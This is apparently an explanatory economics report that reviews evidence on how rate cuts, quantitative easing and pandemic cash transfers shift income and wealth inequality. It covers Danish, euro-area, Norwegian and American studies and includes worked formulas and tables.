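Debt also explains the reversal after a rate cut. House prices rose for a while, but mortgages grew later and stayed higher, partly because owners borrowed against their homes. If the owners spent what they borrowed, they consumed more for a time while their net worth fell. The 2025 version found the same reversal in a long-running survey of American families. The survey is a useful check because households move between the Federal Reserve's wealth groups, and a family whose home gains enough value rises out of the bottom half. The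 estimates for the bottom half are the least certain in the paper, and the group's initial gain after a rate cut could plausibly be zero.

Hatfield, Shah and Makarova (2026), in *Quantitative Easing Impact on Financial Wealth Distribution*, reached a bleaker conclusion about QE. They first estimated how the purchases affected share and bond markets, and then how share returns affected the financial wealth of different groups. Between 2009 and 2012, the top 1% of Americans by financial wealth consistently did better than average, while the bottom half kept losing ground. The gap did not close after the purchases ended. They found similar patterns in Britain, but in weaker data. Financial wealth excludes homes, though, the main asset of the bottom half. And since share prices would have recovered somewhat from the 2009 crash without QE, it cannot explain all of the divergence in those years.

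### What each study measured

A study from the Dutch central bank, published in June 2026, reviewed much of this research and added a model of its own. Haber, Klaver and Wöhrmüller (2026), in *Monetary Policy and Inequality*, simulated a euro-area economy in which households differ in income and savings, and surprised it with a rate cut of about 0.35 points. Inequality rose briefly and then fell. With their study added, the results look like this:

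| Study | Policy | Ranking of households | Outcome | Effect of easing on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenza and Slacalek | bond purchases | income, wealth | Gini coefficients, after 1 year | income slightly down, wealth unchanged |
| Andersen and colleagues | rate cuts | income | income and asset values, after 2 years | up |
| Franconi and Rella | both | wealth | top 1%'s share of wealth, over 6 years | rate cuts: down, then up; purchases: up, then back |
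| Hatfield and colleagues | bond purchases | financial wealth | growth of each group's financial wealth | up |
| Haber and colleagues | rate cuts (simulated) | income, wealth | Gini coefficients, over 2 years | up, then slightly down |

The Danish and euro-area results on wealth mostly agree, though they look contradictory because they use different units. Andersen and colleagues measured gains in asset values as a share of income, and by that measure the top 1% gained three times as much as the middle group. But the top 1% also have far more wealth relative to their income. Their homes, shares and savings, minus debts, are worth 6.7 years of disposable income, against 2.1 years for the middle group. As a share of net wealth, the gain was therefore roughly 9% for the top 1% and 10% for the middle group. Such similar gains would hardly change a Gini coefficient for wealth, and Lenza and Slacalek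 found no appreciable change in theirs for the euro area.

How studies rank households also matters. A young couple with two good salaries and a huge mortgage is near the bottom by wealth but well above the middle by income. When house prices rise, gains like theirs appear as a large gain for the poor in American figures, which sort households by wealth, but as a gain for the comfortably off in Danish figures, which sort them by income. The American bottom half and the lowest-income Danes are therefore quite different people, which helps explain why the first group gained most from a rate cut and the second least.

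The studies' income results differ partly because the policies differed. Rate cuts make existing debts cheaper, and this was the biggest gain for rich Danes. Lenza and Slacalek left interest payments out, which was reasonable because short-term rates were already near their floor in 2015 and bond purchases could not push them much lower. Bond purchases, however, seem to raise share prices more than house prices. Haber and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bügel, Hidalgo and Luetticke, which found that, because of this difference, American rate cuts reduced wealth inequality while bond purchases increased it. The British estimates are consistent with this.

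The studies also define income differently, which can produce strange results. In the Dutch model, the income Gini rises by about 0.008 straight after a rate cut, which would be a large change, but the rise is gone one quarter later. The model counts a surprise rise in asset prices as income in that quarter, so the rich briefly appear to earn a great deal. The Danish tax records include gains on shares only when the owner sells. Lenza and Slacalek counted no gains as income.

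Studies can also disagree because some use the Gini coefficient and others the share of the top 1%, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the poorer half of households own 5% of all wealth, the top 1% own 30%, and everyone in between owns 65%. A rise in house prices lifts the poorer half to 6%, a rise in share prices lifts the top 1% to 30.5%, and the group in between falls to 63.5%. If wealth is equal within each group, the Gini drops from 0.591 to 0.583, even though the top 1% own more than before. Franconi and Rella cite a 2023 study in which De Luigi and colleagues found that bond purchases in the euro area raised the top wealth shares and lowered the wealth Gini. Hatfield and colleagues also say that aggregate measures can hide large shifts at the very top. Top shares are more useful for judging the political power of billionaires, while the Gini is better for judging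 whether the middle is catching up.

These differences cannot explain the conflict over timing. After a rate cut, the top 1%'s share of wealth falls and later rises in the American data, but inequality rises and later falls in the Dutch model. This is probably because the model has no housing market or mortgages. Its poorer households save some of their higher wages, whereas many American households took on more debt. The model's assumption that growth raises low earners' pay more than middle earners' has better support, because French earnings data show the same pattern. The American evidence, though uncertain, deserves more weight for homeowners with mortgages, but the Dutch model may well be right about poor tenants who get more work.

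Surveys and tax records also differ on top incomes, because surveys reach few very rich people and some record the highest incomes only as "above" some limit. Andersen and colleagues think this is partly why Coibion and colleagues (2017), who used American survey data, found that lower rates made incomes more equal. Both studies find that easing has little effect on wage inequality, but they disagree about investment income, where surveys are weakest. *On the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks on Income and Consumption Heterogeneity* (Chang and Schorfheide, 2024), also based on American surveys, found that easing reduced earnings inequality, mostly by getting people out of unemployment, but could not detect any effect on inequality in financial income. Its margins of error are wide. The Danish records are also incomplete, since they omit pension accounts and shares in unlisted companies.

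Unlike the Danish records, Lenza and Slacalek's simulation also relies on the assumption that every home in a country gains value at the same rate. In Denmark, homes gained about 4% at the bottom of the income distribution and almost 7% at the top. But the wealth Gini stayed almost the same when Lenza and Slacalek let expensive homes gain value faster than cheap ones in their 2019 version, so this weakness seems harmless.

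Finally, the share of people who own a home matters. In the 2019 version, house prices rose by almost 2% in Spain and by about a third of that in Germany, where more than half of households rent. Median wealth rose by around 1.5% in most wealth groups in France, Italy and Spain, but barely moved in Germany. Where few people own homes, a housing boom mainly widens the gap between owners and tenants. Even in Denmark, only 37% of the lowest-income fifth own property, against 90% of the top 1%.

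### When spending stops creating jobs

None of these studies found that easier money failed to create jobs, and those that looked at pay found that people on fairly low incomes gained most from the jobs. Even in Denmark, where the rich gained more overall, wage gains were largest below the middle. No one disputes that higher share prices mostly benefit people at the top. There is much less evidence on who consumed more. Danish figures on cars show larger gains for the rich, while in the Dutch model the bottom quarter raises its consumption by more and for longer. Chang and Schorfheide found a slight increase in consumption inequality that could easily be chance.

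How much people at the bottom gain depends on how many people are looking for work when the policy begins. In the 2019 version of Lenza and Slacalek's study, unemployment fell about three times as far in Spain as in Germany, and Spain had by far the most unemployed people. The study's four countries are too few to prove the point, and Spanish firms also hire and fire more readily than German ones. The rate cuts in the Danish study came whether or not Denmark needed them, and Andersen and colleagues warn that cuts made to fight a recession might have different effects. In a deep slump, the wage gains at the bottom would probably be larger.

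If AI lets firms meet extra orders with computing power instead of new staff, extra spending would create fewer jobs. Almost all of the income gain for the poorest fifth in the euro area came from new jobs, so if firms hired half as many people for each extra euro of sales, that gain would shrink from nearly 1% to about 0.5%. The money no longer paid in wages would become profit, which pushes up share prices. Lower interest rates would still raise the value of homes and shares, since that effect doesn't depend on hiring. The lowest-income Danes are already in a similar position, as few of them work and a one-point rate cut did not raise their incomes.

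High unemployment would also become a poor guide to how much monetary easing could help. In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs because customers spend less, and they are rehired when spending recovers. Workers replaced by software may not be rehired at any realistic level of spending. If a central bank responded to this kind of unemployment as it would to a recession, it could end up mainly raising asset prices.

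A cheque avoids the first part of the problem, because the money reaches the household before any firm has to hire anyone. The second part remains, because when the household spends the cheque, less of it becomes wages for other people on low incomes and more goes to shareholders.

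## Who gained from rising asset prices in Norway

The studies so far mostly counted a household as a winner when its assets rose in price. For example, the £350,000 that easing added for the richest tenth of British households is largely a rise in the value of homes, pensions and shares that many of them never sold.

Economists disagree about what such gains are worth. Thomas Piketty, Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez, who study inequality, treat rising asset prices as a shift of real resources to the rich and think governments should tax the gains. Cochrane (2020), a finance economist, argues that much of the increase in wealth inequality comes from higher market values for the same flows of income, and so does not show who can consume more. Paul Krugman made a similar argument in 2021 about landowners in 19th-century England. Falling interest rates would have made their estates more valuable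 on paper, but their tenants would have paid the same rents.

In *Asset-Price Redistribution*, Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue that both sides overlook the buying and selling of assets. A higher price helps sellers and hurts buyers. The size of each person's gain or loss depends on what they trade, which Norway's records show for the whole population.

### Sellers, holders and buyers

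The researchers asked how much money a change in asset prices is worth to a person if nothing else changes, including the rents and dividends that the assets pay. For a single asset the answer is

$$\text{Welfare gain}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} R^{-t} \times \text{Sales}_{i,t} \times \text{Price deviation}_t$$

Here $i$ is a person and $t$ is a year, counted from 0 to the last year studied, $T$. $\text{Sales}_{i,t}$ is the value of what the person sold that year minus what they bought, so it is negative for a net buyer. $R$ is one plus the discount rate. The study uses 5%, so a gain of $1,000 ten years away counts as $614 today. The price deviation is the part of the price that would disappear if the asset had only kept pace with its cash flow:

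$$\text{Price deviation}_t = \frac{PD_t - \overline{PD}}{PD_t}$$

$PD_t$ is the price divided by the yearly cash flow, and $\overline{PD}$ is the same ratio in the baseline.

Suppose the asset that pays $4 a year forever is a share. When the interest rate fell from 4% to 3%, its price rose from $100 to $133, or from 25 to 33.3 times the yearly payment. The price deviation is $(33.3 - 25)/33.3$, or 25%.

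A retiree sells 300 of these shares this year for $40,000. Her gain is 25% of that, or $10,000, which is what the price rise added to the sale. A long-term holder also owns 300 shares and lives on the $1,200 a year they pay in dividends. Her wealth has also risen by $10,000, but her gain is zero because she sells nothing. A young worker buys the retiree's shares to save for old age. He loses $10,000 because he pays $40,000 instead of $30,000 for the same $1,200 a year.

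The holder's gain is counted as zero even though she could sell, because reinvesting the $40,000 at the new rate of 3% would still give her $1,200 a year. She gains only if she decides to spend the money sooner than she had planned. For a small price change, this gain is negligible because she had already chosen the plan she liked best (economists call this the envelope theorem). House prices in Norway changed a lot, so the researchers later estimated this gain too.

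A floating-rate loan in effect renews every year, so a fall in rates helps borrowers in proportion to what they owe. If the young worker borrows the whole $40,000 at 3% and only ever pays the interest, he pays $1,200 a year. He would have paid the same on $30,000 at 4%, the old price and rate, so he is no worse off. Real buyers do worse because they have to repay the larger loan, and because house prices can rise by more than cheaper mortgages make up for.

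### Twenty-five years of transactions

Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its tax authority collects records of what people own, mostly from banks and employers. The study covers everyone who was an adult at some point between 1994 and 2019. The researchers could see each house sale directly, but they inferred most share trades by subtracting the effect of price rises from the change in the value of a person's shares. They also traced ownership through as many as ten layers of companies and attributed a family firm's borrowing and share purchases to the family.

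As a baseline they used the average ratio of price to cash flow between 1992 and 1996. Afterwards the rental yield on housing (a year's rent as a share of the price) fell by 5.7 percentage points on average. Mortgage rates fell by 2.5 points, deposit rates by 1.3 and the cash yield on companies by only 0.7. Housing therefore moved more money between Norwegians than anything else did:

| Welfare gain, thousands of 2011 dollars | The 1% who lost most | Average person | The 1% who gained most |
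|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | −295 | −5 | +414 |
| Debt | −218 | +17 | +203 |
| Deposits | +67 | −2 | −16 |
| Shares and businesses | −62 | 0 | +61 |
| Total | −507 | +10 | +662 |

Most people were far from these extremes. The middle half of the population fell within a range of only $31,000, because many people spend roughly what they earn and trade few assets.

Almost everybody had paper gains, which averaged 16.4% of total wealth. Fagereng and colleagues include the value of future earnings and benefits in total wealth. Welfare gains averaged zero by the same measure and were only loosely related to paper gains. Of the fifth of Norwegians with the largest paper gains relative to their wealth, about one in six was in the bottom fifth for welfare gains, presumably because they were still buying assets.

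The losers were mostly young. People aged 15 or under at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 on average, because they later bought homes from older people at high prices. Cheaper mortgages offset only part of this loss. Working-age adults also gained, and those who were between 20 and 40 in 1993 gained $25,400 on average, as much as those between 40 and 60. Many in the younger group probably bought homes before prices had risen far relative to rents, and then had large mortgages when interest rates started to fall in 2001.

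The researchers ranked people by wealth within their own age group. The richest 1% gained $73,000 on average, and the poorest 1% gained $8,000. The gain was about 1.8% of total wealth throughout the 20th to 80th percentiles and 3.1% for the top 1%, who gained more mainly because they were selling shares while people below them were buying. The paper gains of the top 1% were far larger, at 44.5% of total wealth, so only about 7 cents of each dollar that rising valuations added to their fortunes made them better off in these 25 years. The gains still favoured the rich, and the country's total gain becomes a loss if a dollar that goes to a poorer person is given enough extra weight.

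### The state's side of the trade

Every sale has a buyer, so the gains and losses from a pure price change must sum to zero. According to the national accounts, Norwegian households as a group gained about $8,000 per person, mostly by paying lower interest on their debts. Foreigners gained $13,700 per Norwegian, and the Norwegian government lost $21,700 per Norwegian.

The government lost because Norway puts its oil and gas revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds mostly foreign shares and bonds. The state was buying over $7,000 worth of foreign shares per person every year, at rising prices, and earning less and less on its loans. With world prices instead of Norwegian ones for the foreign assets, the loss comes to almost $30,000 per person. (A government that started buying AI shares today would be in a similar position if their price kept rising faster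 than their profits.)

Households will eventually pay for this through higher taxes or smaller benefits than they would otherwise have had. The researchers did not estimate which households would pay, but they say it may well be the young, who have already lost on housing.

The results would look different in the United States. Listed shares make up about 20% of household wealth there, compared with about 3% in Norway. American mortgages mostly have fixed rates, so a fall in rates helps fewer borrowers. The American government is a large net borrower, so lower rates help it at the expense of its bondholders.

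### What owners gain without selling

The basic formula leaves out two reasons why a higher price can help someone who has no plan to sell.

One is that assets serve as security for loans. Norwegian banks charge higher interest rates when a mortgage is large relative to the value of the home. On actual loans, the rate was 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher for a mortgage worth the whole house than for a very small one. One bank's published price list implied a gap of a full point. Suppose the gap is one point, and a family owes $240,000 on a $300,000 house. If the house gains 10%, the mortgage falls from 80% of its value to 73%, and the family saves about $175 a year without moving. This is a real gain, but it is small next to the $30,000 rise in the value of the house.

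Costly credit also has an opposite effect. People who pay a lot to borrow care more about money now than later, so distant gains are worth less to them. The two effects nearly cancelled out on average, but they added as much as $98,000 for the 1% of people they affected most.

The other reason is that nobody can fully insure against a bad career. People tend to buy a house when things are going well and to sell assets when they lose a job or their business fails. High prices therefore cost them money when they have plenty and bring in money when they are short. Even owners who never expect to sell have more to fall back on if something goes wrong. For Norwegians who were 10 years old at the start, counting this benefit reduces the average loss from $17,000 to $13,000, or to $6,000 if people are strongly averse to risk.

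The researchers made two further adjustments. They allowed for people changing their trades when prices change, and for prices that stay high after 2019 and return only slowly to the old ratio:

| Welfare gain by age at the end of 1993, thousands of 2011 dollars | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | −12.6 | +25.4 | +25.3 | +10.6 |
| Effect of uninsured income risk | +4.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
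| Effect of borrowing against assets | +1.9 | −1.4 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Effect of changed trades | −9.5 | +8.8 | +12.0 | +4.8 |
| Effect of prices after 2019 | +6.6 | +6.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| All together | −4.3 | +42.8 | +39.3 | +10.9 |

The effects interact, so they do not add up to the last row. The large numbers for changed trades come mostly from the technical choice of a 2.5% discount rate instead of 5%, which makes all later gains and losses count for more. The ranking of the age groups barely changes, but the loss of the youngest shrinks by two thirds. This smaller loss is only partly reassuring, because the table leaves out people born after 1994. If prices stay high after 2019, today's middle-aged will be able to sell to them at those prices too.

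### When profits raise the price

Everything above holds cash flows fixed. AI may change them, and then the formula needs another term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} R^{-t}\left(\text{Shares}_{i,t-1} \times \Delta\text{Cash flow}_t + \Delta\text{Earnings}_{i,t}\right)$$

$\text{Shares}_{i,t-1}$ is the number of shares the person owns at the start of year $t$. $\Delta\text{Cash flow}_t$ is the change in what each share pays, and $\Delta\text{Earnings}_{i,t}$ is the change in the person's income from work.

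Go back to the $4 share, but now leave the interest rate at 4% and let AI raise the yearly payment to $5.33. The price goes to $133 again, so a wealth survey would record the same rise. The welfare gains, for 300 shares each and with future payments discounted at 4%, are different:

| | Interest rate falls to 3% | AI raises the payment to $5.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Retiree who sells | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
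| Long-term holder | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Young worker who buys | −$10,000 | $0 |

The holder receives an extra $400 a year forever. The young worker pays $10,000 more but gets extra payments worth $10,000. Fagereng and colleagues derive the same pattern in a small model where an old generation owns land and a young one buys it. Even Cochrane, in *Stop Worrying about Wealth Inequality*, accepts that an owner is truly wealthier when an asset's price rises because people expect its income to grow, but he thinks this does not describe today's market values, at least on average.

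The worker breaks even only if his wages stay the same. If the company earns more because it replaced workers like him, and his pay falls by $400 a year, he loses $10,000 whether or not he buys shares. Shareholders gain from this kind of AI windfall even if they never sell.

Telling the two kinds of price rise apart is harder than it sounds. The price of an asset whose payment $D$ grows at a rate $g$, when buyers demand a return of $r$, is

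$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

With a payment of $4, the price is $133 if $r$ falls from 4% to 3% or if $r$ stays at 4% and buyers expect 1% growth, so the ratio of price to cash flow is the same in both cases. Fagereng and colleagues measured price deviations from this ratio, and they rely on a large literature which finds that the ratio moves mostly with the returns investors demand and much less with expected growth. That is a reasonable assumption for Norwegian houses but a poor one for shares of AI companies, since expected growth is the main reason to buy them.

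Yields on inflation-protected government bonds are a fair measure of the safe part of $r$. If those yields fall after a central bank announces a money-financed transfer, and long-lived assets of all kinds gain value, including houses and water companies, the rise comes mostly from a lower $r$. If AI shares jump after an earnings report while bond yields hold steady or go up, the rise comes mostly from a higher $g$. Researchers could measure the changes in yields and prices within hours of the news, much as Lenza and Slacalek did with the ECB's press conferences. Bond yields don't capture the extra return that investors demand for risk, which can change while yields stay the same.

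It also becomes clearer over time who gained. If the expected profits arrive, after inflation and the cost of new data centres, the shareholders' gain was real. Otherwise, those who sold early gained at the expense of those who bought, as happened when interest rates fell. An AI cheque could also raise both profits and valuations at once, since households might spend some of it on AI companies' products.

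A policy that raises asset prices can also change future wages. In a model by Hirano and Stiglitz (2025), easier monetary policy without suitable financial regulation leads people to borrow and speculate on land, and investment in productive capital falls. The generation that lives through the boom gains, but later generations lose because the economy grows more slowly. The price term alone includes only the transfer from land buyers to sellers, not the lost growth.

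### Rising prices with falling inequality

Higher asset prices need not widen the wealth gap. The ECB working paper *Asset prices, wealth inequality, and welfare* (Hui, 2025) models an economy of entrepreneurs, who own risky private businesses and save a lot, and traditional savers, who hold safe assets such as government bonds. In the model, the entrepreneurs' higher returns alone are enough to produce rising asset prices, falling safe interest rates and growing wealth at the top.

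When the supply of safe assets grows, for example because the government issues more debt, entrepreneurs can hold some of them. Less of their wealth then depends on their own firm, so they accept a smaller reward for risk, and the safe interest rate rises. In an invented example, buyers of a business want a return of 6% a year, which is the safe rate of 1% plus 5% for risk. A business that pays $4 a year is then worth $67. If the safe rate rises to 2% and the reward for risk falls to 3%, buyers want only 5%, and the business is worth $80. Its price has risen by a fifth, and the interest on savings has doubled. From then on, the entrepreneurs' wealth grows more slowly, and the savers' share of wealth increases.

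Savers always gain in this model. Entrepreneurs lose while their share of wealth is small, because they need high returns to grow. They gain once they are rich enough to care more about a safe return on the wealth they already have.

By this logic, quantitative easing (QE) and cheques could push inequality in opposite directions, because QE only swaps one safe asset for another, while a cheque financed by debt or new money adds to the total supply of safe assets. But the result is purely theoretical, and everyone in Hui's model has savings. A tenant who spends the whole cheque has no safe assets on which to earn the higher interest, and may have to help pay that interest through taxes if the government's borrowing costs rise.

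## Where the American pandemic payments ended up

The United States sent cheques to most of its population three times during the pandemic, so economists have several years of data on where the money went. These debt-financed transfers came to about $814 billion in all. Greenwood, Laarits and Wurgler (2022), in *Stock Market Stimulus*, worked out when each round first reached bank accounts, using card spending in poorer areas and posts on an online forum about the cheques:

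| First deposits | Total paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2020 | $276 billion | $1,643 |
| 30 December 2020 | $147 billion | $955 |
| 12 March 2021 | $391 billion | $2,341 |

In the first round, single people earning under $99,000 and married couples earning under $198,000 received payments that shrank as income approached those limits. Congress also spent roughly $680 billion on extra unemployment benefits and about $800 billion on loans to small firms, most of which the government later forgave, according to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022).

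### What people did with the cheques

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a given period. With a quarterly MPC of 0.4, a household spends $40 of a $100 cheque within three months. Whether it saves the other $60 or uses it to repay debt, its net worth rises by $60.

In a July 2020 survey of American consumers by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, recipients said they had spent, or planned to spend, about 40% of their first cheque on average. Only 15% had mostly spent it, while 33% had mostly saved it and about half had mostly repaid debt. In Census Bureau surveys reviewed by Greenwood and colleagues, the share of households that mostly saved or invested their cheque rose from 9.3% in the first round to 18.7% in the third. Both figures are probably too low because many people did not answer the question.

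Other records broadly agree with the surveys. Shopping in low-income areas jumped as soon as the deposits arrived, and credit card customers repaid more of what they owed and missed fewer payments. Bank data from JPMorgan Chase, which Aggarwal, Auclert and colleagues (2023), in *Excess Savings and Twin Deficits*, analysed, show checking-account balances leaping after each round. Among the 80% of accounts with the smallest balances, the extra money drained away quickly. A few quarters later, most of what remained was in the largest accounts. (Individual customers can move between these groups, so the data do not follow the same people over time.)

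Americans spent a smaller share of these cheques in the first months than they had of similar payments in earlier recessions, probably in part because many restaurants had closed and few people were travelling. Cheques sent in normal times might therefore lead to more spending, and sooner.

Greenwood and colleagues combined several surveys and estimated that recipients put 10% to 15% of the money, or about $100 billion, into shares. Small investors made about 7% of share trades in the first three days of each round, up from about 6.4%. In the first two rounds, the shares they favoured rose 5% to 7% within days, beyond what market movements would explain. But the market as a whole barely moved, and the third round, the largest, had no visible effect on prices. A little of the money also went into cryptocurrency. In *Uncovering Retail Trading in Bitcoin*, Divakaruni and Zimmerman estimated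 that the first cheques raised the price of Bitcoin by 0.6%. In Hong Kong, which paid every adult permanent resident about $1,290 in July 2020, share prices and trading volumes also rose when the money arrived.

Recipients who bought shares passed little of the payments' value to existing shareholders. A recipient who buys $500 of shares still has $500 of wealth, and the seller has swapped shares for cash. Existing owners gain only from the rise in price, which was largest for small companies and low-priced shares, and these make up little of a rich family's holdings. Shareholders probably gained more from the first relief law as a whole. The stock market rose 17% in the three days when it became clear that Congress would pass it. But that law authorised over $2 trillion of spending, including help for airlines and hospitals, and nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the cheques.

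### The savings left over

In *Excess Savings during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Federal Reserve economists Aladangady, Cho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much more Americans saved than they would have without the pandemic. They extended the 2015–2019 trends in income and spending and added up the departures from them. Excess savings peaked at about $2.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2021 and were still $1.7 trillion, or 6.7% of GDP, in mid-2022.

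In mid-2022, the top half of households by income held $1.35 trillion of the savings built up during the pandemic. The bottom half held only about $350 billion, or $5,500 per household, though it had received about $1.5 trillion in government transfers by the end of 2021. That $5,500 was still a lot for households that had kept about $8,000 in their bank accounts in 2019.

The split between income groups is much less certain than the total, because the paper has no direct data on each group's spending. It assumes that spending in the bottom half rose about 10% above its trend in 2020 and stayed well above it. If the bottom half had kept to its old trend in 2020, it would have had about $750 billion left. It would have had to spend nearly 25% more than usual in 2021 to use up all its savings by the end of that year, and the paper finds no sign of that.

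Household-level and national accounting seem to disagree about where the savings came from. Aladangady and colleagues attribute the savings of the richest quarter mainly to spending they gave up. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that government deficits explain the vast majority of excess savings, and the virus almost none. Both can be right. Suppose a rich couple stops eating out and saves $5,000, and a waiter loses $5,000 of pay and tips. The country has saved nothing extra. If the government then borrows $5,000 and sends it to the waiter, he can pay his rent and buy food as before. The government owes $5,000 more, and the couple still has the $5,000 they saved, though they never received a cheque.

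International data fit this explanation. In the rich countries that Aggarwal and colleagues compared, each extra dollar of government deficit was associated with 79 cents of extra private saving after five quarters.

### How $100 trickles up

One person's spending is another person's income, so when a household spends its savings at a shop, the money moves to the shopkeeper's account. *The Trickling Up of Excess Savings* (Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, 2023) made this point against 2022 forecasts that Americans would use up their pandemic savings within a few quarters. The government bonds that paid for the cheques also still exist, and somebody has to hold them until the government pays them off.

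Their model turns this into three equations. Every quantity is a difference from what would have happened without the transfer.

$$c_i = m_i\,a_i \qquad\quad Y = \sum_i c_i \qquad\quad \dot a_i = \theta_i\,Y - c_i$$

Group $i$ has extra assets $a_i$ and spends them at a rate $c_i = m_i a_i$, where $m_i$ is fixed. Total extra spending across all groups, $Y$, is also total extra income. Each group earns a fixed share $\theta_i$ of that income, so its assets change at a rate $\dot a_i = \theta_i Y - c_i$. The government keeps its debt constant, so the extra assets of all groups always add up to the original transfer. The richest group has $m_i = 0$, so it never spends its extra assets.

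For the United States, the model divides households by wealth into the bottom 80%, the next 19% and the top 1%. These groups earn 47%, 38% and 15% of all income, and their quarterly marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Because money flows continuously in the model, the formula $m = -\ln(1-\text{MPC})$ converts each MPC to a continuous rate, which is 0.51 for the bottom 80% and 0.22 for the next 19%. The model assumes that some savings had already trickled up by mid-2022, so that of every $100 of savings, the bottom 80% held $60, the next 19% held $30 and the top 1% held $10.

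At the start, the money moves at these rates:

| Dollars per quarter | Bottom 80% | Next 19% | Top 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 30.65 | 6.69 | 0 | 37.34 |
| Income from that spending | 17.55 | 14.19 | 5.60 | 37.34 |
| Change in savings | −13.10 | +7.50 | +5.60 | 0 |

The bottom 80% do most of the spending but get back less than half of the income it creates. The next 19% get richer at first, because they earn more from other people's spending than they spend themselves. Later their savings shrink too. Solving the equations forward gives the following path, in dollars per $100 of original savings:

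| | Bottom 80% | Next 19% | Top 1% | Extra spending so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 year | 30 | 42 | 28 | 120 |
| After 3 years | 16 | 33 | 51 | 276 |
| After 5 years | 11 | 23 | 67 | 378 |
| After 10 years | 4 | 9 | 87 | 514 |
| In the end | 0 | 0 | 100 | 600 |

In this model, the top 1% eventually ends up with all of the money, however the government first divides it. Even a transfer that goes entirely to the poor eventually raises wealth inequality.

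Auclert and colleagues calculate the $600 in an online appendix. The top 1% starts with $10 and finishes with $100, so it has to collect $90. It collects 15 cents of every dollar that anyone spends. Other people must therefore spend $90 ÷ 0.15, or $600.

### Who consumed the $600

The bottom 99% did all the extra consuming, so the last row of that table does not prove that the cheques were a gift to the rich. Each group's extra consumption equals its extra earnings plus the savings it used up. The bottom 80% used up their $60 and earned 47% of $600, or $282, so they consumed an extra $342. The next 19% consumed an extra $258. The top 1% consumed nothing extra, but it holds $100 of additional government bonds, which it may one day spend or leave to its children.

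The bottom 80% therefore gained most when measured by consumption, but the top 1% gained everything when measured by final wealth. The bottom 80% had to work for the $282, because all the extra income in the model is pay for extra work. The gain is large for someone who would otherwise have been unemployed and smaller for someone working overtime.

The $600 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the economy has idle capacity. In the model, wages adjust slowly and people work more whenever demand rises. If everyone already had as much work as they wanted, the extra spending would push up prices, and the country could not consume much more than before. The second is that the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at zero, however strong demand becomes. The government therefore pays no real interest on its extra debt and does not need to raise taxes to cover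 it.

The authors tried several variations and calculated how long the extra spending lasts, measured by the average delay before a dollar of it takes place:

| Assumption | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Spending creates no income for anyone else | 3 quarters |
| Benchmark, as above | 20 quarters |
| Lower MPCs (0.3 and 0.1) | 38 quarters |
| People foresee the boom | 8 quarters |
| The central bank raises real rates when demand is high | 8 quarters |

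The last two have the same delay for different reasons. People who foresee higher incomes spend some of them in advance, so the boom is bigger and the money moves up faster. Higher real interest rates make the boom smaller, but they also encourage saving, especially by wealthier groups, so bonds reach the top sooner. Tight money therefore reduces consumption by the bottom 80% without preventing the later concentration of wealth. Tight money is also closer to what happened, since the Federal Reserve raised rates steeply from March 2022.

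In a *Q&A* with SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Auclert said that a tax on the wealthy, such as a capital gains or wealth tax, would be the most effective way to undo the rise in wealth inequality if the government used the revenue to buy back its bonds.

### Does the money really end up with the top 1%?

The weakest assumption in the model is that the richest group spends none of its extra wealth. According to the paper, this group need not be rich Americans. It could be foreigners, companies that keep their profits, pension funds, or a government that collects taxes and repays debt. Aggarwal and colleagues developed the foreign version, in which some of each cheque pays for imports and a country that borrows more than the world average eventually owes all of the excess to people abroad.

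Bardóczy, Sim and Tischbirek (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a different conclusion about timing in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Excess Savings*. They used a much more detailed model, in which people can lose their jobs, investment responds to interest rates, and taxes eventually rise to reduce government debt. In their simulation, households had used up nearly all of the savings by early 2025, and even the top quarter by income took less than four years. People also earn income from one another's spending in this model, but higher interest rates, lower asset prices and higher taxes more than offset it, so the savings run out slightly faster than they would without these effects.

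The Fed model matches the estimates through 2022, when households had spent a little over half of the peak amount. Auclert and colleagues' benchmark describes those years poorly, because in it the total can change hands but cannot fall. One reason for the mismatch is that by mid-2022 Americans had paid $745 billion more in personal taxes than the old trend implied, according to Aladangady and colleagues' accounts, so a lot of the money had gone back to the Treasury. Auclert and colleagues' accounting still holds, though, wherever the government does not repay the debt, and someone must own the bonds.

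The top 1%'s share of wealth has climbed to a record, but this cannot show whether the model is right, because the rise it predicted is very small. CBS News put the group's wealth at about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, when its share was 31.7%, which implies that all households together owned roughly $172 trillion. In the benchmark, about $41 of every $100 in savings would have moved to the top 1% in the three years after mid-2022. On savings of $1.7 trillion, that is $0.7 trillion, or 0.4% of all household wealth. According to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, the group's wealth grew by $5.2 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026 alone.

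The timing also suggests that something other than the cheques drove the rise in wealth inequality. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) describes wealth inequality as level in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and attributes the later surge mainly to three years of strong share prices. Deposits might be a better test, since unspent cheque money starts there. The top 1%'s share of deposits barely changed, from 23.5% in late 2024 to 23.7% in late 2025, according to FRED's *Share of Deposits Held by the Top 1%*, but one year is too short to reveal a process that takes a decade.

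Federal Reserve staff (2021) warned that they had not directly observed how savings were distributed after 2019. They had extended the pattern from that year's survey, using historical relationships that probably did not hold during the pandemic. Their figures for the pandemic quarters therefore cannot be used to track where the money went.

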